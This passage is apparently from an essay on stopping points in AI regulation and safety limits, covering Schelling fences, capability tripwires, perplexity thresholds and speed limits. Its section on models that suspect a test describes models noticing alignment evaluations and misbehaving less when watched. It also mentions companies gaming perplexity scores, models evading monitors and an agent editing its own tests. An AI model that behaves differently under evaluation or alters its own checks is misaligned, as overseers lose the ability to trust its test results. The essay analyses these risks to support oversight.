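5. Monitoring and licensing keep out newcomers, and useful research slows or stops.

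The third step could plausibly lead to the fourth through what Volokh called enforcement need. Monitoring might be narrow at first, since only a few large data centers can train the most advanced models. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a cluster about a thousandth of the size would be enough after ten years. Officials enforcing an unchanged limit would have to watch more and more machines, even if legislators never passed a stricter law. They could avoid this only by accepting that the limit would eventually stop working, or by relying on defenses against the systems that got through.

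Such a ban would also be difficult to reverse. A new federal department would have staff and a budget, and companies would be accustomed to its licenses, which would give people reasons to keep it. Few voters would campaign for products that nobody had been allowed to build. The ban would meet the third condition for a ratchet better than any of the state laws do.

The weak step in the argument is the one from disclosure to the ban. Sanders, who called AI a "national emergency" in December, bases the case for a ban on the danger of AI, not on anything that companies disclosed under SB 53. A country without disclosure laws might get such a bill just as soon, or even sooner if a serious accident happened when there were no milder rules to strengthen. The sponsors also haven't moved only toward more control. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority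 for the next Congress. Critics could reply that a narrow ban is a better first step toward a broad one, and that the sponsors have said openly that they want both. That is a good reason to examine the narrow ban closely, but not to oppose disclosure, which has many supporters who do not want a ban.

### A driver, or legislators who simply want more

AI laws might become stricter because each law causes the next, or because legislators keep responding to more capable AI. The series of laws would look the same either way, but rejecting the first law would prevent the later ones only if each law causes the next.

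Amodei's proposals for federal legislation show how hard it can be to separate the two. He starts with risk assessments for commercially released models, which Anthropic, the company he heads, has long supported. He would extend these assessments to every new frontier model that a company starts to train or use internally, and would let the government block training as well as releases. An opponent could fairly describe this as the slide from disclosure to licensing, set out in advance.

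A disclosure law would contribute to part of that slide, because companies that already write risk assessments for released models can write more of them with little extra work, and officials who read them will know better what to ask for next. But the reason Amodei gives for going further is that AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another, which would be just as true if no state had passed a law. Someone who supports disclosure and opposes licensing would therefore gain little by fighting disclosure. They would do better to oppose the power to block models when legislators propose it, or to ask for a disclosure law that expires unless legislators renew it.

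## What makes a stopping point hold

Someone who wants disclosure but not licensing, or a coding agent but not an AI system that designs its own successors, needs a stopping point between the two. Any stopping point on a continuum is a little arbitrary. A person who reaches it can always ask why one more step would matter, so refusing that step may look irrational.

### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) answered with a story. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because the change is tiny and he could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again. Suppose he would tolerate a drop to 95% of his original reluctance, but no further. He plans to take five pills and stop.

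At 95%, however, Gandhi cares a little less about pacifism. If he will now tolerate another drop of five points, he goes on to 90%, and so on until he is a murderer. His plan to stop at 95% starts to fail with the first pill, because at 99% he would already accept 94%. Each pill leads him to the next by changing what he wants, whereas the self-torturer wants the same things at every setting of her dial.

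He could refuse the first pill, but he would give up $5 million to avoid a change he considers harmless. Alexander suggests that he swear to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The threat must still deter him after five pills have changed him. If he expects to take five more pills after breaking his word, the possessions must be worth more to him than $5 million, not just the $1 million he would get for the sixth pill.

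Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked as well, but these stood out, so each person could expect the other to think of them. People can settle on a limit the same way, without negotiating.

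Another of Alexander's examples shows why it can be rational to respect an arbitrary limit. A man playing a computer game wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight another ten minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. But 12:10 does not stand out, so if he passes midnight he has no obvious place to stop. At midnight, then, he is choosing between stopping and probably playing all night. If passing midnight raises the chance of a sleepless night from 10% to 70%, the first ten minutes matter a great deal, even though losing ten minutes of sleep hardly matters in itself. The reasoning depends on that prediction, and a player who has often stopped at 12:10 runs a much smaller risk by playing past midnight.

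Groups can need fences too. Alexander imagines a country where 49% of people are atheists who hate religion and 51 small religions have 1% each. If banning a religion removes its followers from politics, the third ban gives the atheists a majority, 49 of the remaining 97. A follower of any small religion should therefore oppose the first ban, even on a religion she dislikes. But Alexander concedes that people can sometimes move a fence without losing it. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and this exception to free speech has become an accepted line of its own.

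### A visible line in the wrong place

A number can stand out yet be unrelated to where danger begins. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a round number, 10^26 computing operations in training, to define a frontier model. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, often much less, including some that advanced the frontier. Training methods had improved so much that developers could build the most capable models without reaching the threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

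If a limit proves too high, legislators can lower it to another round number that is just as easy to recognize. If methods keep improving, legislators will have to lower it again, and each change makes the limit look less final. When nobody knows exactly where danger begins, it is better to choose a recognizable limit on the safe side. If the best place to stop is 73, for example, a limit of 70 gives up a small benefit, while a limit of 80 may not prevent the harm at all.

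### What a line needs

Standing out is not enough, because people can still misjudge, evade or ignore a line they all recognize. For a line to hold, several other things have to be true:

- People can measure whether they have reached it. Otherwise everyone can honestly believe that it is still ahead.
- It is hard to game. Once a measurement has consequences, people have a reason to change the number without changing the danger.
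- People reach it before they lose control, with enough room to notice and stop.
- Everyone whose crossing would matter accepts it. One company's restraint achieves little if a competitor does the same thing a month later.
- Someone can enforce it when stopping is costly. Gandhi's friend can do this because the friend takes no pills.

How far below the danger level a limit must be set depends on how fast AI is improving. METR's horizon for AI models was recently doubling every 3.6 months. If a company tests its models every three months and needs another month to act, the horizon can grow 2.2-fold before the company stops. A company that considered a 100-hour horizon dangerous would therefore have to set its limit at about 46 hours. Even that limit would be too high if progress came in a sudden jump.

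The 14-day limit on embryo research meets most of these conditions. Anyone can count days, and in Britain the limit is law. But it faced little pressure for decades, while AI companies' limits have come under pressure much sooner.

### Tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes tripwires, the most common kind of line in AI companies' policies. A tripwire is a capability dangerous enough to require strong and perhaps expensive protections. It is part of an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to delay if a model has the capability but the protections are not in place. A tripwire is therefore a stopping point only for a developer that lacks the protections.

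Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could do enormous damage, such as those with a nontrivial chance of causing a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. Protections against them should also be hard to provide, since developers can adopt easy ones at once. His six candidates include advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a biological weapon, and automating AI research. His criteria help with choosing and measuring a line, but he deliberately leaves aside how to enforce it.

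Most tests in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous task. Such tests stop being informative once models pass them, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. Karnofsky proposes using a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help. Karnofsky thinks that if a model passes a limit eval, developers should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability and act accordingly. This rule is useful because it lets developers settle how to handle the remaining doubt before they have a product waiting for release.

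Anthropic had to make such a judgment in November 2026. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons, but it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that month, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

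Better tests would not fully answer this doubt, because a test can show only what an existing model can do. If one model falls well short of the threshold and the next is far beyond it, even a perfect test would reveal this only after the dangerous model exists. Testing before anyone uses the model could still prevent harm, but the company would have had no warning and might not have its protections ready. Developers also cannot set a tripwire for an ability they have not thought of, and *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns more broadly that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering.

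OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity did better as a measurement. The company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical by the start of September, and AISI said in December that the Zero Energy results supported this rating for both Astra models. But OpenAI released both, because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model and doesn't require a halt. The threshold therefore worked as a tripwire. AISI tested the models with those safeguards off, so its results don't show whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI decided that itself. The Critical rating is easy to trust because a lower one would have been more convenient for OpenAI, but an outside check matters more for its judgment of the safeguards, which allowed it to release a product.

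### A limit measured by perplexity

Every tripwire needs its own test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed using one number, perplexity, to compare all companies' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale for perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2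 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity remains useful after models answer every benchmark question correctly, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But there may be little time to agree on a limit. If log perplexity keeps falling by 0.156 a year, as it has since February, OpenAI could reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model.

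Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity is a good research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it misses whatever a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison that Kaplan made from OpenAI's own models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log perplexity | Capability score |
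|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Low perplexity is therefore a sign that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with high perplexity may be capable too. Companies could treat a score below the limit as one reason to stop, but should not treat a higher score as permission to continue.

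Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists ways to make a model's score look worse without weakening the finished product, such as changing the last part of training or testing it on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't buy a model for its perplexity, so a company could do this with almost no harm to its business. To look weaker on a broad index of capabilities, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

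Even honest companies would struggle to compare their scores. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with a total log loss of 960. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this, but for now each company also tests its models on its own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. An independent evaluator could test every model on the same secret text.

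Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, since the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

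Kaplan would track capabilities after training, whether models can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would be harder to game than perplexity, but some would come after the model was fully trained. A company could use perplexity as an early warning and the other measures to decide whether to go on. However, none of them shows where the limit should be. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Not all the important companies had joined in, either. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their curves, people were still calling on Google to publish its own.

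### A limit designed to move

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, quotes its two principles in a commentary with the same title. The principles are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

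That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, because a limit that companies intend to lift one day can still hold if the condition for lifting it is hard to meet. If they must first find a successor to today's monitors, and nobody finds one, the limit stays. For this to work, companies would have to agree on what counts as success before they reached the limit, and let someone other than the company that is waiting decide whether it had succeeded.

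Altman's summary is looser. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". Confidence can grow merely because the last few steps went well, which is the reassurance argument again. People with better AI tools can do more, so if those gains count as human capabilities, each new model could help to raise the limit on the next one. Gandhi's limit moves in the same way when he always lets himself drop five points below his present reluctance. A limit can change and still work as a stopping point if the steps themselves do not change it.

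### Models that suspect a test

All of these lines depend on tests, and tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it notices one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has found a similar trend in its own models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

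Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of them. A company with a limit of 1% would approve the model, although the model's rate of misbehavior in ordinary use could be 25 times as high as in the tests.

That is the worst case, and the 96% figure doesn't show that it is happening. A model can suspect a test and still behave the same way. It might also be just as suspicious in ordinary use, and then the tests would be a fair sample of its behavior. To interpret the figure, evaluators need to know how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one, and how its behavior changes when it suspects one.

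The problem affects findings of safety much more than findings of danger, because a model can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy is still good evidence of what they can do, even if they detected that the network was artificial. A finding that a model has *not* reached a threshold, like Anthropic's on novel weapons, is more vulnerable to this problem. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 hid any biological skill, but someone has to rule that out before relying on the result.

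Developers can make tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. They can also monitor models during training and everyday internal use, as OpenAI does. But AISI finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening too. Developers should therefore leave a larger margin before a threshold as their models get better at recognizing tests.

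### Limits on each step and limits on the total

OpenAI proposes to limit how capable AI may become before safeguards improve. Amodei instead called for a "speed limit", and Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research on more capable ones is an example. Companies can accept a limit on pace more readily because it never requires them to stop for good, but for the same reason it can only delay a dangerous level of capability.

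Delaying the next step also doesn't limit its size. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's point that companies held back by a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better training methods. The delay helps more if safety improves faster than capability during it. Lorica plans to watch whether people are getting better at monitoring AI systems, which is a sensible way to judge.

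A limit on the total has a different weakness, because a company can overshoot it in a single step. Anthropic's unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its capability index, according to 机器之心. Suppose companies agreed that no model should exceed 190. A six-point step from the November model would reach 192.3, and Anthropic might find this out only by testing the finished model. If steps can be as large as six points, a company has to stop once it passes 184 to be sure of staying within the limit. With smaller steps, it could safely get closer to 190.

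The company with the coding agent can use both kinds of limit. It could bar the agent from editing its own tests unless an outside evaluator agrees, and grant at most one other permission between reviews. If something then goes wrong, the staff know which permission to withdraw first, and the agent still cannot change the tests they use to find out why.
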